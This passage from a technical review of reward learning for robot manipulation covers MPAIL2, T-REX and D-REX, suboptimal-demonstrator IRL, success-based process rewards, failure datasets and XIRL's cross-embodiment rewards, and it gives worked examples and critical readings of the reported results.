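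The few teams that did use real robots usually gave them extra help with learning. Guided cost learning needed only about 100 attempts per task, but it relied on visual features trained in advance. In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) had a Franka arm infer a reward from camera images while it practised four tasks, such as hanging a cloth on a hook. Practice raised success rates by 30% to 70% over behaviour cloning, but the policy was also trained to copy the demonstrated actions. *Teach a Robot to FISH* (2023) used one minute of demonstrations for each of several real tasks, with three types of robot, and learned corrections to an existing, imperfect policy.

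### How MPAIL2 works

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, by Tyler Han and colleagues at the University of Washington, removes these aids. Their method, MPAIL2, receives only what the cameras and joint sensors recorded during the demonstrations. It gets no actions, rewards, simulator or pretrained networks. Its six parts all start from scratch and keep training as the robot practises:

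1. The *encoder* compresses two 64-by-64-pixel images and the arm's joint and gripper readings into 512 numbers, called the latent state z.
2. The *dynamics model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. It trains together with the encoder, and the aim is to predict latent states up to seven steps ahead.
3. The *reward*, r(z, z′), scores two successive latent states. Training raises the average score of the demonstrations and lowers that of the robot's own past steps, with the gradient penalty described earlier.
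4. The *value*, Q(z, a), estimates the return from a state and action onwards, so that plans can take account of what happens after they end.
5. The *policy* proposes seven actions at a time.
6. The *planner* tests 512 seven-action plans inside the dynamics model, about 5% of them from the policy. It keeps the best 64, samples new plans around them and repeats this five times. The robot carries out the first action of the result, and then the planner starts again.

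A plan's score is the discounted sum of its seven predicted rewards plus its discounted final value. The arm acts about ten times a second, so a plan covers only 0.7 seconds, and the final value matters a great deal. Suppose the cup is approaching the laptop. Going straight on has predicted rewards that sum to 3 and a final value of 4, while turning aside has rewards that sum to 2 and a final value of 9. Ignoring the discount, the scores are 7 and 11. The planner weights each plan by exp(score/2), so turning aside gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight, although going straight on has the higher predicted reward over the next 0.7 seconds.

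This design is meant to handle a reward that keeps changing. The planner scores new plans under the latest reward at every step, whereas a policy network has to be retrained before its actions reflect the change. The value function and policy train on predicted rewards several steps ahead, so a change in the reward reaches earlier states faster than it would with one-step updates. The reward function trains on everything the robot has done, which gives it some basis for scoring the unusual states that the planner considers.

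The encoder and dynamics model don't train on the reward. Han and colleagues tested this choice in simulation by letting errors in the reward and value also adjust the encoder. In four of five runs, the latent states of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of training. The reward could then no longer separate demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and the average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

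### Results on two robot arms

The team used a Franka arm to push a block past a line and to do the mug-and-plate task, and a Kinova Gen3 arm to pick up a block and place it past a line. An operator recorded 10 demonstrations for each block task and 15 for the mug-and-plate task. The study included more than 96 training runs from scratch, three per method on each task, and 50 test trials per task.

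One comparison method was a *diffusion policy*, a strong form of behaviour cloning, which also received the demonstrated actions. Another was reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD), which received the actions and either a hand-written reward or an operator's labels. In the table of success rates, "best" is the most successful version saved during training, and "last" is the final one.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | Without planner, best | Without planner, last | Cloning | RLPD |
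|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 100% | 62% | 64% | 34% | 94% | 0% |
| Pick-and-place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 16% | 12% | 0% |
| Mug on plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 2% | 34% | 0% |
| Block pushing, video only | 63% | 59% | 29% | 26% | 26% | 0% |

MPAIL2 reached 82% on pick-and-place in under 40 minutes, including resets and computation. Its advantage over cloning came largely from recovering after mistakes. The cloned policy often missed the block and carried on with an empty gripper. MPAIL2 did the same at first, but after about ten minutes it had learned to go back and retry the grasp.

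In the video-only version, the demonstrations were images from the camera beside the table, and the reward scored only the part of the latent state that came from that camera. The videos were of the same robot, so this result doesn't show that MPAIL2 can learn from videos of a person's hands.

### How choosing the best version affects the comparison

MPAIL2 saved a version every ten attempts. The researchers chose the best one by running test trials on the saved versions and using the success labels, which a robot learning on its own wouldn't have. Choosing the version with the highest score also inflates the reported result, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If a run has five saved versions that all truly succeed 70% of the time, and each gets 17 trials, the best of the five will score about 82% on average.

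Luck of this kind could explain the whole gap between 68% and 82% on pick-and-place, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between 62% and 100% on block pushing, where the robot seems to have got worse with further training. The other methods that practised on the robot had their best results selected in the same way, so those comparisons are fair. Cloning produced a single policy with no practice, so the "best" column favours MPAIL2 over it.

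When the last versions are compared, cloning clearly beats MPAIL2 on block pushing, and the two methods are about equal on the mug task. MPAIL2 keeps a large lead on pick-and-place and on the video-only task. Cloning's 94% on block pushing may be unusually good, since it scored 26% on the same task in the opposite direction, where MPAIL2 scored 88% at best and 80% at the end. Han and colleagues found that cloning was reliable when objects started in positions surrounded by demonstrated ones, and often failed when they started elsewhere. Ten demonstrations may or may not cover the range of starting positions well.

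The zeros for RLPD are harder to interpret. It showed no improvement on block pushing even with 300 attempts, twice the normal budget. But it was the second-best method in a simulated version that gave it the block's position instead of images. Its published successes on real robots have also almost all used a pretrained visual encoder. Han and colleagues present their result as a comparison for small budgets without pretraining, so it doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

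### Which parts mattered

Removing parts of MPAIL2 one at a time shows how much each contributed. Without the planner or the dynamics model, it becomes the adapted version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method mentioned earlier, which learned to reach towards the objects but never completed a task on either arm. Adding the dynamics model raised the best pick-and-place result from 0% to 16%, and adding the planner raised it to 82%. A version that trained its reward, value and policy only on recent attempts did so badly in simulation that the team didn't try it on a robot.

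The planner's benefit may be temporary. In simulated block pushing from images, the team ran the same saved versions with the planner and with the policy's average action alone:

| Training iteration | With planner | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 22% |
| 200 | 70% | 36% |
| 300 | 41% | 34% |
| 400 | 36% | 58% |
| 500 | 34% | 63% |

The reward changed quickly at first and then settled, which gave the policy time to adapt. The reward's agreement with true performance didn't fall late in training, so the team attributes the reversal to the planner's search. The size of the late drop is uncertain, because another evaluation in the paper puts MPAIL2 at 73% on this task after the same amount of training. Training the policy to copy the planner might help. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) does this periodically in a similar system that plans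 corrections to a cloned policy. In simulation, that system beat cloning even when cloning had five to ten times as many demonstrations.

The team also compared rewards based on pairs of states with rewards based on states and actions. Both led to about the same number of successes in simulation. Late in training, however, rankings of the robot's attempts by the state-pair reward still correlated weakly with their true returns (0.27), while rankings by the state-action reward were no better than chance. By then the robot's actions resembled the demonstrator's in both good and bad attempts, so only the outcomes distinguished the good from the bad. Sharma and colleagues also favor leaving actions out on hardware because a large network takes time to respond, so the best action for the robot may differ from the one a person chose in the same state.

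### Rewards fitted before practice begins

Other recent studies keep the reward from changing during practice by learning it first and then freezing it. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for a Franka arm from five demonstrations per task. Their system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper and objects. A language model writes a short program that estimates progress from the positions of these points, and a numerical search tunes the program's constants. During practice, the arm receives reward for progress as well as for success, which a classifier detects.

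Xu and colleagues trained the policy with RLPD, which never succeeded on the real arms in the MPAIL2 study. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training. ReWiND is another learned progress reward, trained on a large collection of robot data as well as the demonstrations.

| Task | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
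| Inserting a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

RLPD can therefore learn quickly on a real arm when it has an informative reward. But FLORA depends on pretrained vision and language models and takes one to eight hours to fit each reward, so its 20 minutes aren't directly comparable with MPAIL2's 40.

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, froze a reward based on a much larger model, with 3 billion parameters. The model learned from demonstrations to predict how many steps remained in a task, and the reward was the drop in that prediction. If the prediction goes from 60 steps to 57, the reward is 3. On a real block-pushing task, practice raised success from about 62% to 87% while adding only about 3% to the number of recorded episodes for that task. Cloning alone did about equally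 well with 20% and 80% of the demonstration data, so more recordings would probably have helped much less than practice did. Each experiment still took around 20 hours on three or four robots.

A robot can also learn a reward from touch. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) learned a progress reward from sensors on a gripper's fingers and added it to an ordinary task reward. Success at picking up a real cube rose from 37% to 97%. They trained the policy on recorded data, which avoids running a half-trained policy on the robot.

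A frozen reward can be tested before practice starts, and it stays fixed while the policy is learning. However, unlike an online reward, it isn't updated when the robot finds a way to exploit it. The frozen rewards here used pretrained models, failed attempts or a separate success signal. MPAIL2 had none of these, so the studies don't settle which approach is better.

### Planning a run

**Interaction budget.** The MPAIL2 results suggest allowing 100 to 200 attempts, or roughly 35 to 70 minutes, for a small tabletop task. The best versions came after an average of 100 attempts for block pushing, 140 for pick-and-place and 150 for the mug. Results varied by 12 to 15 percentage points between runs on the last two tasks, so a single run isn't enough to judge a change to the method. Testing five saved versions with 17 trials each adds 85 attempts, more than half as many as the training itself.

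Starting from networks trained on a related task can shorten practice. When the direction of the push was reversed, MPAIL2 reached its best result after 60 attempts with transfer, compared with 140 from scratch. Transferring only the encoder and dynamics model worked about as well as transferring everything, so the old reward contributed little. The last version of the policy scored lower with transfer, however, at 64% compared with 80% from scratch.

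At each reset in the MPAIL2 study, a program chose the object's starting position and a person put the object there by hand. Letting the program choose prevents the operator from unconsciously picking easy positions. The learning method included no safety measures, so safety came from a fixed boundary on the arm's movements.

Two methods reduce the labour. Sharma and colleagues trained a second policy to undo the task, which required demonstrations of undoing it as well. Ghasemipour and colleagues let blocks stay where they ended up, and one operator looked after all the robots, stepping in only when a block fell off the table or a station hadn't been shuffled for five minutes. Leaving objects in place suits tasks in which the end of one attempt is a reasonable start for the next. It doesn't suit a task such as dropping a cup in a bin, because the cup has to be taken out before the next attempt.

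**When to stop.** Neither approach has a reliable stopping rule. Ghasemipour and colleagues also saw success rates fall when they trained past the peak, so freezing the reward doesn't prevent the problem. For block pushing, Han and colleagues suspect that the reward became too strict. The demonstrations never showed recovery from a slipped block, so a precise enough reward might penalize the robot for necessary corrections.

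The safest course is to save versions regularly, choose one using a first set of trials, and report its success on a second set. If time allows only a few trials, some should test the last version with the planner switched off.

**Signs of a collapsing reward.** A shrinking gap between the reward for demonstrations and the reward for the robot's attempts is ambiguous, because it also shrinks when the robot improves. Several other checks help to tell the two apart:

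- Keep some early failures aside. A sound reward should still score them below the demonstrations.
- Measure the spread of the demonstrations' latent states. If they bunch together, the encoder is discarding the information that the reward needs.
- Score one fixed set of recorded steps with each saved reward. Rankings that keep changing late in training mean that the policy is still chasing a moving target.
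- Compare the reward with an untrained network. On real block pushing, Han and colleagues found that untrained reward networks could correlate with the block's final distance from the goal about as strongly as trained ones. Only the trained rewards consistently had the right sign, so a strong correlation by itself is poor evidence that a reward measures progress.

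## Using flawed, ranked and failed demonstrations

Most of the methods so far reward a robot for behaving like its demonstrator, which limits how well it can perform. Suppose a nervous person always carries the cup along the wide, 3-metre detour. A reward that scores her recordings above every alternative can't penalize length, so the robot has no reason to take the shorter detour. Slack and noise models can handle occasional lapses, but here every recording has the same fault.

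In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) attribute the difficulty of outperforming the demonstrator to the field's usual aim of finding a reward that justifies the demonstrations. They instead look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

### Learning from a ranking

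Their method, T-REX, starts with recordings ordered from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and training adjusts the network until better recordings have higher returns. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns two returns into the probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If B has a return of 3 and A has a return of 1, the probability that B is ranked above A is e³/(e¹ + e³) = 20.1/22.8 = 0.88. Training minimizes the sum of −log P over the ranked pairs. This pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the ranking puts B first and 2.13 if it puts A first, so pairs that the reward orders incorrectly have the most influence. A reward of zero everywhere gives each pair a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so it no longer fits perfectly.

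The formula applies the Boltzmann model, with two options, to a person's judgment instead of her movements. She has to recognize a better attempt but doesn't have to produce one. The lower-ranked recordings provide the alternatives to compare with the better ones, so fitting the reward requires no planning or practice on the robot.

Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs to compare, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short clips from them and gives each clip the rank of its recording. Some of these ranks are wrong, because a poor attempt can contain a good stretch.

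The cup example shows how a robot can use a ranking to find a better path than any it was shown, and how this can fail. Suppose the nervous person records paths of 3, 4 and 5 metres, all clear of the laptop, and ranks the shorter ones higher. If the reward is a weight times length, the weight must be negative, and the 2-metre detour that she never showed scores higher than all three recordings. But the 1-metre direct path, which crosses the laptop, scores even higher. Because all her recordings avoided the laptop, the ranking contains no information about crossing it. Extrapolating beyond her best attempt works only if the properties that separate her good attempts from her bad ones are still the ones that matter there.

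A follow-up paper gives a condition that guarantees an improvement. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved that the learned policy beats the demonstrator if

J(π*) − J(demonstrations) > m + 2e/(1 − γ).

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the optimal policy π* under the true reward. On the right, e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and m is the largest difference between the features that π* collects and those that the learned policy collects. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 points of return to the right side. The result explains why bad demonstrators are easier to beat than good ones, but nobody can check the condition beforehand, because that requires the true reward.

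### What the early experiments showed

The scores from 2019 are now mainly history, but the failures are still useful. T-REX learned eight Atari video games from 12 recordings each, made by partly trained programs. It beat the best recording in seven of them. Four of the games show the range of outcomes:

| Game | Best recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
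| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true scores of new recordings poorly, but the policy still learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no recording showed. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is correct.

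T-REX doesn't need perfect rankings. On the simulated Hopper robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When online workers ranked the Atari recordings, they put between 63% and 88% of pairs in the right order, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also did about as well on most of the simulated robot tests when it ranked recordings by time, assuming that a learner's later attempts are better. Ranking by time might suit hand-guided robots, because Vanc and colleagues found that people's repeated demonstrations typically became more direct.

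A variant called D-REX makes its own ranking:

1. Train a cloned policy on the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run it many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels and five runs at each.
3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, using one demonstration for each simulated robot and ten for each game. The best demonstration was often poor. On Half-Cheetah, D-REX raised the score from 188 to 973, which is still less than a tenth of the expert's score in Chen and colleagues' later experiments. To check that D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive, the team also trained agents with a constant reward of 1 per step. D-REX outperformed these agents in every game except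 Pong.

D-REX depends on noise making behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex tasks. In the cup example, if the demonstrator always moves the arm over the laptop, random actions tend to push it away. The arm then spends less time above the laptop in the noisier runs, so D-REX learns to reward time spent there. Adding noise can show which parts of a demonstrator's behaviour take skill, but it can't identify a mistake she makes every time.

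### When no demonstrator is optimal

A ranking also requires someone to decide which attempts are better, which is difficult if people are good at different parts of a task. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a limit on each person's mistakes instead. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a number εₖ, the most that she could fall short of the best possible return. The method keeps every reward R for which

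max J(π) − J(πₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k,

where the maximum is over all policies and both returns are measured under R. Because two rewards can differ only in scale, the rewards must also be non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions.

Two poor demonstrators can together identify a path that neither took. Suppose each metre subtracts 1 point from the return and each second above the laptop subtracts w points. The return is then −1 − w for the direct path, −2 for the detour and −3 for the wide detour.

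- Ana always takes the direct path, and we know that she is at most 3 points short of the best path. If w were above 4, she would be more than 3 points behind the detour. So w is at most 4.
- Ben always takes the wide detour, and we know that he is at most 1 point short. If w were below 1, the direct path would be best and he would be more than 1 point behind it. So w is at least 1.

No path is better than the ordinary detour for any w from 1 to 4. A maximum-entropy fit to the same recordings would treat the detour's absence as evidence against it.

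The result depends on the declared limits. If Ben's limit were 1.5, w could be as low as 0.5, and the direct path might be best. If his limit were 0.9, no value of w would fit, so we would know that something was wrong. Other errors can go unnoticed. If the true w is 3 but Ana is declared to be at most 1 point short, the method restricts w to at most 2 and discards the true reward. The analysis therefore assumes that the declared limits never exclude a true reward.

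Under that assumption, adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards. It does so whenever at least one remaining candidate would put the newcomer over her limit. The main theorem gives conditions under which the shrinking goes far enough. Let π* be the policy that is truly optimal, and call a reward wrong if π* falls more than δ short under it. For every wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator and a reference reward that satisfy these conditions:

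- π* is optimal under the reference reward.
- The demonstrator's shortfall under the reference reward is within δ of her declared limit.
- Moving from the reference reward to the wrong one raises the return of π* by more than it raises hers.

Under the wrong reward, she then falls short of optimal by more than her limit allows, so the method excludes that reward. If the method can exclude every wrong reward this way, π* is at most δ short of optimal under any reward that remains. None of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal, but their limits must be tight and their mistakes must be different enough to rule out every wrong reward.

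The set still contains constant rewards, so Kim and colleagues choose the candidate reward under which the average demonstrator outscores a known bad policy, such as random movement, by the largest margin.

The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The error was how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the demonstrators' pooled behaviour, and almost none of them knew how to use any given portal.

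Their criticism of ranking is less convincing. They construct a case in which T-REX gives its highest reward to the wrong action, even though every comparison it receives is correct. In this case, a good demonstrator and two mediocre ones all beat a bad one, but nobody compares the good demonstrator with the mediocre ones. T-REX normally uses a full ranking, which would include those comparisons.

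The practical problem is finding the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits when the right ones are unknown, then tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. Their other experiment used a language model, so the approach has not yet been tested on a robot.

### Paying for states that come before success

Failed attempts provide a contrast set that somebody has already labelled. A robot produces plenty of them during practice, and Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, turn them into a reward. They assume that a person or a sensor can tell whether each attempt succeeded. A robot could learn from this signal alone, but it comes only at the end, and the robot has to work out which of several hundred earlier actions mattered. Success visitation matching adds feedback at every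 step:

r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ × clip[log(w⁺(s, a)/w⁻(s, a))].

The outcome reward r_out is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The number w⁺ is the fraction of past successes that included this state and action at this point in the attempt, and w⁻ is the same fraction for past failures. Clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β. If a grip on the cup appears in 60% of successes and 20% of failures, the logarithm is log 3 ≈ 1.10. With λ = 0.1, that grip adds 0.11 to the reward.

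On a robot, a classifier estimates the ratio because camera images almost never repeat exactly. The added reward then has the same formula as AIRL's, log D − log(1 − D), but the classifier is trained on different data. AIRL uses all of the robot's attempts as negative examples, even the successful ones, while here the successes are added to the positive examples and only the failures are negative.

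Extra rewards can change what the best policy is, as when Kostrikov and colleagues' robot gained by putting the cup back and lifting it again. Tsao and colleagues proved that this one doesn't stop the robot from succeeding. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the frequencies are exact counts, any policy that maximizes the new reward also maximizes the chance of success. The proof has two parts:

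- Once success has become impossible, the robot is in states that no successful attempt has ever passed through. Every remaining step earns the lowest possible added reward, −λβ.
- A route that still leads to success earns at least −λβ at each step, plus 1 for succeeding.

For example, if the lowest reward is −2 and ten steps remain, a route that can no longer succeed earns −20, while a successful one earns at least −19. The best policy therefore never takes an action that rules out success.

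The guarantee is narrower in practice because a neural network may give a high reward to a state that can't lead to success if it resembles one that can. This would never happen with exact counts. The theorem also covers only the outcome that r_out measures. If success means only that the cup lands in the bin, and the robot crossed the laptop in most early successes, the added reward will encourage it to cross the laptop again.

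The experiments mostly improved policies that had already learned from demonstrations. The team trained a real WidowX arm to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. Success rose above 80% on all three tasks. With the outcome reward alone, the robot failed to improve on the corn and drawer tasks. In a simulated task, learning slowed as the researchers replaced more of the negative examples with successes, so the failures helped learning in a way that the extra successes did not.

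The new reward's advantage over older methods depends on where training starts. When simulated robots learned from scratch with 200 good demonstrations, the new reward did about as well as Ho and Ermon's method, which doesn't use success labels. Nearly all of a robot's attempts fail early in training from scratch, so the two classifiers are trained on almost the same data.

### Which failures are worth collecting

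Someone who wants to fix a reward before practice starts has to collect failures separately. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four ways of doing this with a Franka arm. In order of cost per recording, from highest to lowest, they were:

| Source | How the team produced the failures | Recordings per task |
|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | A person guided the arm through a failure, reset the objects and replayed the motion on camera | 5 |
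| Robot attempts | A pretrained policy, π₀, tried the task | 20 |
| Human video | A person failed on purpose with their own hands | 20 |
| Simulation | A program altered a successful motion in a virtual copy of the scene, for instance by opening the gripper early | 30 |

Each set except the robot attempts included one success. People scored the real recordings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 according to how much of the task was complete, and the simulator scored the simulated ones. The five tasks were putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups.

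The team used each source to fine-tune a separate copy of Robometer, a large pretrained model that estimates progress from video. They tested the copies on 250 new recordings, 50 per task, made by two policies that had supplied no training data. People had scored these recordings too, so the team could measure how well each copy ranked the attempts and recognized successes.

With five recordings per task, all four sources improved Robometer. Hand guidance helped most, and human video produced better rankings than the robot's own attempts, even though the video shows hands instead of a gripper. Giving the same recordings as examples to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, without training it barely changed its estimates of progress.

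More data often made the reward worse. Fine-tuning on ten robot attempts per task worked as well as fine-tuning on five hand-guided failures, but using 20 attempts was worse than no fine-tuning. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task, but with 25 to 30 the reward did worse than the original model. Human video made about the same difference at every dataset size. Larger datasets also meant longer training, so the extra recordings themselves may not have been the cause of the harm. Realistic graphics made no difference with five simulated recordings per task. With ten, only the realistic version improved the reward, although the two versions also used different simulators.

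### Training the robot on the corrected rewards

To test whether fine-tuning the reward model helped the robot learn better, the researchers had π₀ practise three of the tasks with the original Robometer or one of the four fine-tuned copies, using the best dataset size for each source. π₀'s network stayed fixed while a smaller policy learned to choose the random noise that π₀ turns into actions. A person also marked each success, so no condition relied on the learned reward alone. The researchers then ran 20 trials per condition on each task, in random order and without knowing which reward had trained the policy.

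Averaged over the three tasks, success was 40% with the original reward and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned ones. Hand guidance had the highest average. The results differed greatly between tasks:

- **Removing the lid.** The original reward led to 80% success, and the fine-tuned ones to between 70% and 100%. All the rewards rose sharply when the lid came off, so there was little to correct.
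- **Pouring.** Success was 35% with the original reward and 60% with the one trained on simulated failures. In one failed attempt that people scored at 0.4, the original reward climbed to 0.77 just because the cup moved.
- **Stacking cups.** Practice with the original reward lowered success from 45% to 5%. The scene contained some cups that were already stacked, and the reward estimated about 50% progress before the robot had touched anything.

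The cup-stacking result is the study's clearest evidence that a reward can depend on the scene instead of the task. Successes fell from nine to one, and with 20 trials, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Most of the other differences are much less certain. If a policy succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 39% to 78%. Even the improvement from 35% to 60% in pouring (7 successes to 12) could easily be luck. Pooling the three tasks gives 60 trials per source, with 44 successes for the best source and 36 for the worst. The interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +30 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either a large advantage for hand guidance or none. Reliably detecting a true difference of 13 points would take about 190 trials per source.

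These calculations account only for chance variation in the trials. The team trained one policy for each reward and task, and another training run could have turned out differently. On two tasks, Han and colleagues' runs of MPAIL2 differed from one another by about as much as the best and worst sources do here.

The evidence that fine-tuning on failures helps at all is stronger, though it relies heavily on one task, cup stacking. Without that task, the original reward's average would be 57.5% instead of 40%. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that the cheaper sources are competitive with hand guidance, but a safer conclusion is that the study was too small to rank them.

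The 250 recordings don't settle the ranking either. Across the 15 combinations of reward and task, the robot's success had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward ranked the recorded attempts and 0.24 with how well it recognized successes. With so few combinations, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Only the original cup-stacking reward did badly on both the recordings and the robot. A set of scored recordings can catch a badly broken reward before practice begins, but it's a poor way to choose between rewards that roughly work. Until larger studies show which source works best, it makes sense to start with the one that's easiest to collect, use no more than about ten recordings per task, and check that the reward stays low before the robot has done anything.

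## Learning from videos of a different body

Videos of people doing household jobs are far more common than recordings of robots doing them. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues showed that videos of human failures can improve a reward for a gripper, but they started from a large pretrained reward model. Other methods learn the whole reward from videos of people or other robots, then use it to train a robot whose body appears in none of the videos. Roboticists call a body, together with its joints, gripper and the actions it can take, an *embodiment*.

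When the demonstrator has a different body, most of what the earlier methods compared is missing or no longer matches. The video doesn't include motor commands, and estimating them from the hand's motion works only partly. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, explains that a hand can move in more ways than a gripper, so different hand motions can turn into the same robot command, and some have no robot equivalent. The states also differ, so a reward can end up depending on the skin visible in the image instead of on the cup.

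Different bodies may also work at different speeds and use different strategies. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, filmed nine hands and tools moving five pens into one cup and then into another. A bare hand took 11 seconds on average and a set of clamps took 38, so the same moment in two videos could show very different stages of the task. The hand could carry all the pens at once, but tweezers had to move them one at a time. The videos still share the order of events and the effect on the objects, and a reward can be based on either.

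### Matching videos by progress

XIRL uses the order of events in the videos. A neural network φ, the *encoder*, turns each video frame into a short list of numbers called its embedding. Zakka and colleagues train the encoder to give frames from the same stage of the task similar embeddings, whichever body is doing it. They use *temporal cycle-consistency*, a training method that doesn't require anyone to label the stages. It finds a frame's closest match in another video, finds that match's closest match in the first video, and checks whether the result is the starting frame.

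Write uₖ for the embeddings of the first video's frames and vₖ for those of the second. One cycle from frame t has four steps:

1. Give each frame of the second video a weight that falls with its distance from uₜ: αₖ = exp(−‖uₜ − vₖ‖²) / Σ exp(−‖uₜ − vⱼ‖²).
2. Average the second video's embeddings with these weights. The result, ṽ = Σ αₖvₖ, is the *soft nearest neighbour*. Unlike a single closest frame, it changes smoothly as the encoder changes, so gradient descent can improve it.
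3. Cycle back by weighting the first video's frames in the same way: βₖ = exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²) / Σ exp(−‖ṽ − uⱼ‖²).
4. Calculate the average frame number on return, μ = Σ βₖk. The loss is (μ − t)².

Suppose each embedding is a single number, and frames 0, 1 and 2 of the first video have embeddings 0, 2 and 4. The table follows frame 2 through two other videos, one of another successful attempt and one of an attempt that never gets beyond the starting state.

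| | Successful attempt | Attempt that goes nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the second video | 0, 2.2, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Weights α | 0.00, 0.04, 0.96 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Soft nearest neighbour ṽ | 3.93 | 0 |
| Weights β on return | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| Average frame number μ | 1.977 | 0.018 |
| Loss (μ − 2)² | 0.0006 | 3.9 |

An encoder that gave every frame the same embedding would always return to the middle of the video, with a loss of 1 for frames 0 and 2. The loss therefore penalizes this useless constant solution, which earlier methods had to rule out with a contrast set.

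The second column shows why the method needs successful demonstrations. The embeddings of 0, 0 and 0 are correct because the failed attempt made no progress, but the loss is large. The encoder can reduce the loss by spreading the embeddings out to something like 0, 2.2 and 4, perhaps by using the position of the hand. The last frame of a failure then has the same embedding as the last frame of a success.

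After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder and average the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations. This average, g, represents the finished task. The reward is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where κ is the average distance between the first frames and g. In the example, g and κ are both 4, so the three frames of the first video earn −4, −1 and 0. The robot gets feedback at every step without having to follow any particular demonstration or keep to its speed.

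Fitting this reward requires no practice on the robot and took about half an hour on one graphics card in the main tests. However, the only states the reward is trained to score below success are earlier moments of successful attempts, so its scores for mistakes depend on how the encoder generalizes to images unlike any in the demonstrations.

### Tests on bodies missing from the videos

The main tests used X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulator seen from above, in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a goal zone. Zakka and colleagues built four bodies for it: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper with two movable arms. They trained a policy for each body on the true reward and recorded 1,000 successful attempts by each. The long stick could sweep all three blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often had to move them one by one.

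For each test, the team trained the encoder on videos of three bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. The table gives the average length of the demonstrations and the amount of practice allowed. The equivalent time on a physical robot is calculated from the simulator's rate of eight steps a second.

| Body | Demonstration length | Practice steps | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
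| Long stick | 48 steps | 75,000 | 2.6 hours |
| Medium stick | 60 steps | 225,000 | 7.8 hours |
| Short stick | 82 steps | 500,000 | 17 hours |
| Gripper | 111 steps | 500,000 | 17 hours |

Zakka and colleagues ran each test five times, with 50 evaluation episodes at each checkpoint, and plotted the results as learning curves. On held-out bodies, XIRL's reward trained policies faster than the other learned rewards, which included a classifier that recognized final frames and a method that matched videos by time, assuming that all bodies work at the same speed. XIRL's reward also matched or beat the simulator's true reward, which gives no feedback until a block reaches the zone.

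This is good evidence that a reward can transfer to a different body under favourable conditions. The camera covered the whole workspace, the background never changed, and the policy received the exact positions of the blocks instead of images. The three training bodies also used a range of strategies, so the encoder was trained on examples of both sweeping all the blocks at once and moving them one at a time. Someone who trains a robot from human video usually has examples from only one kind of body.

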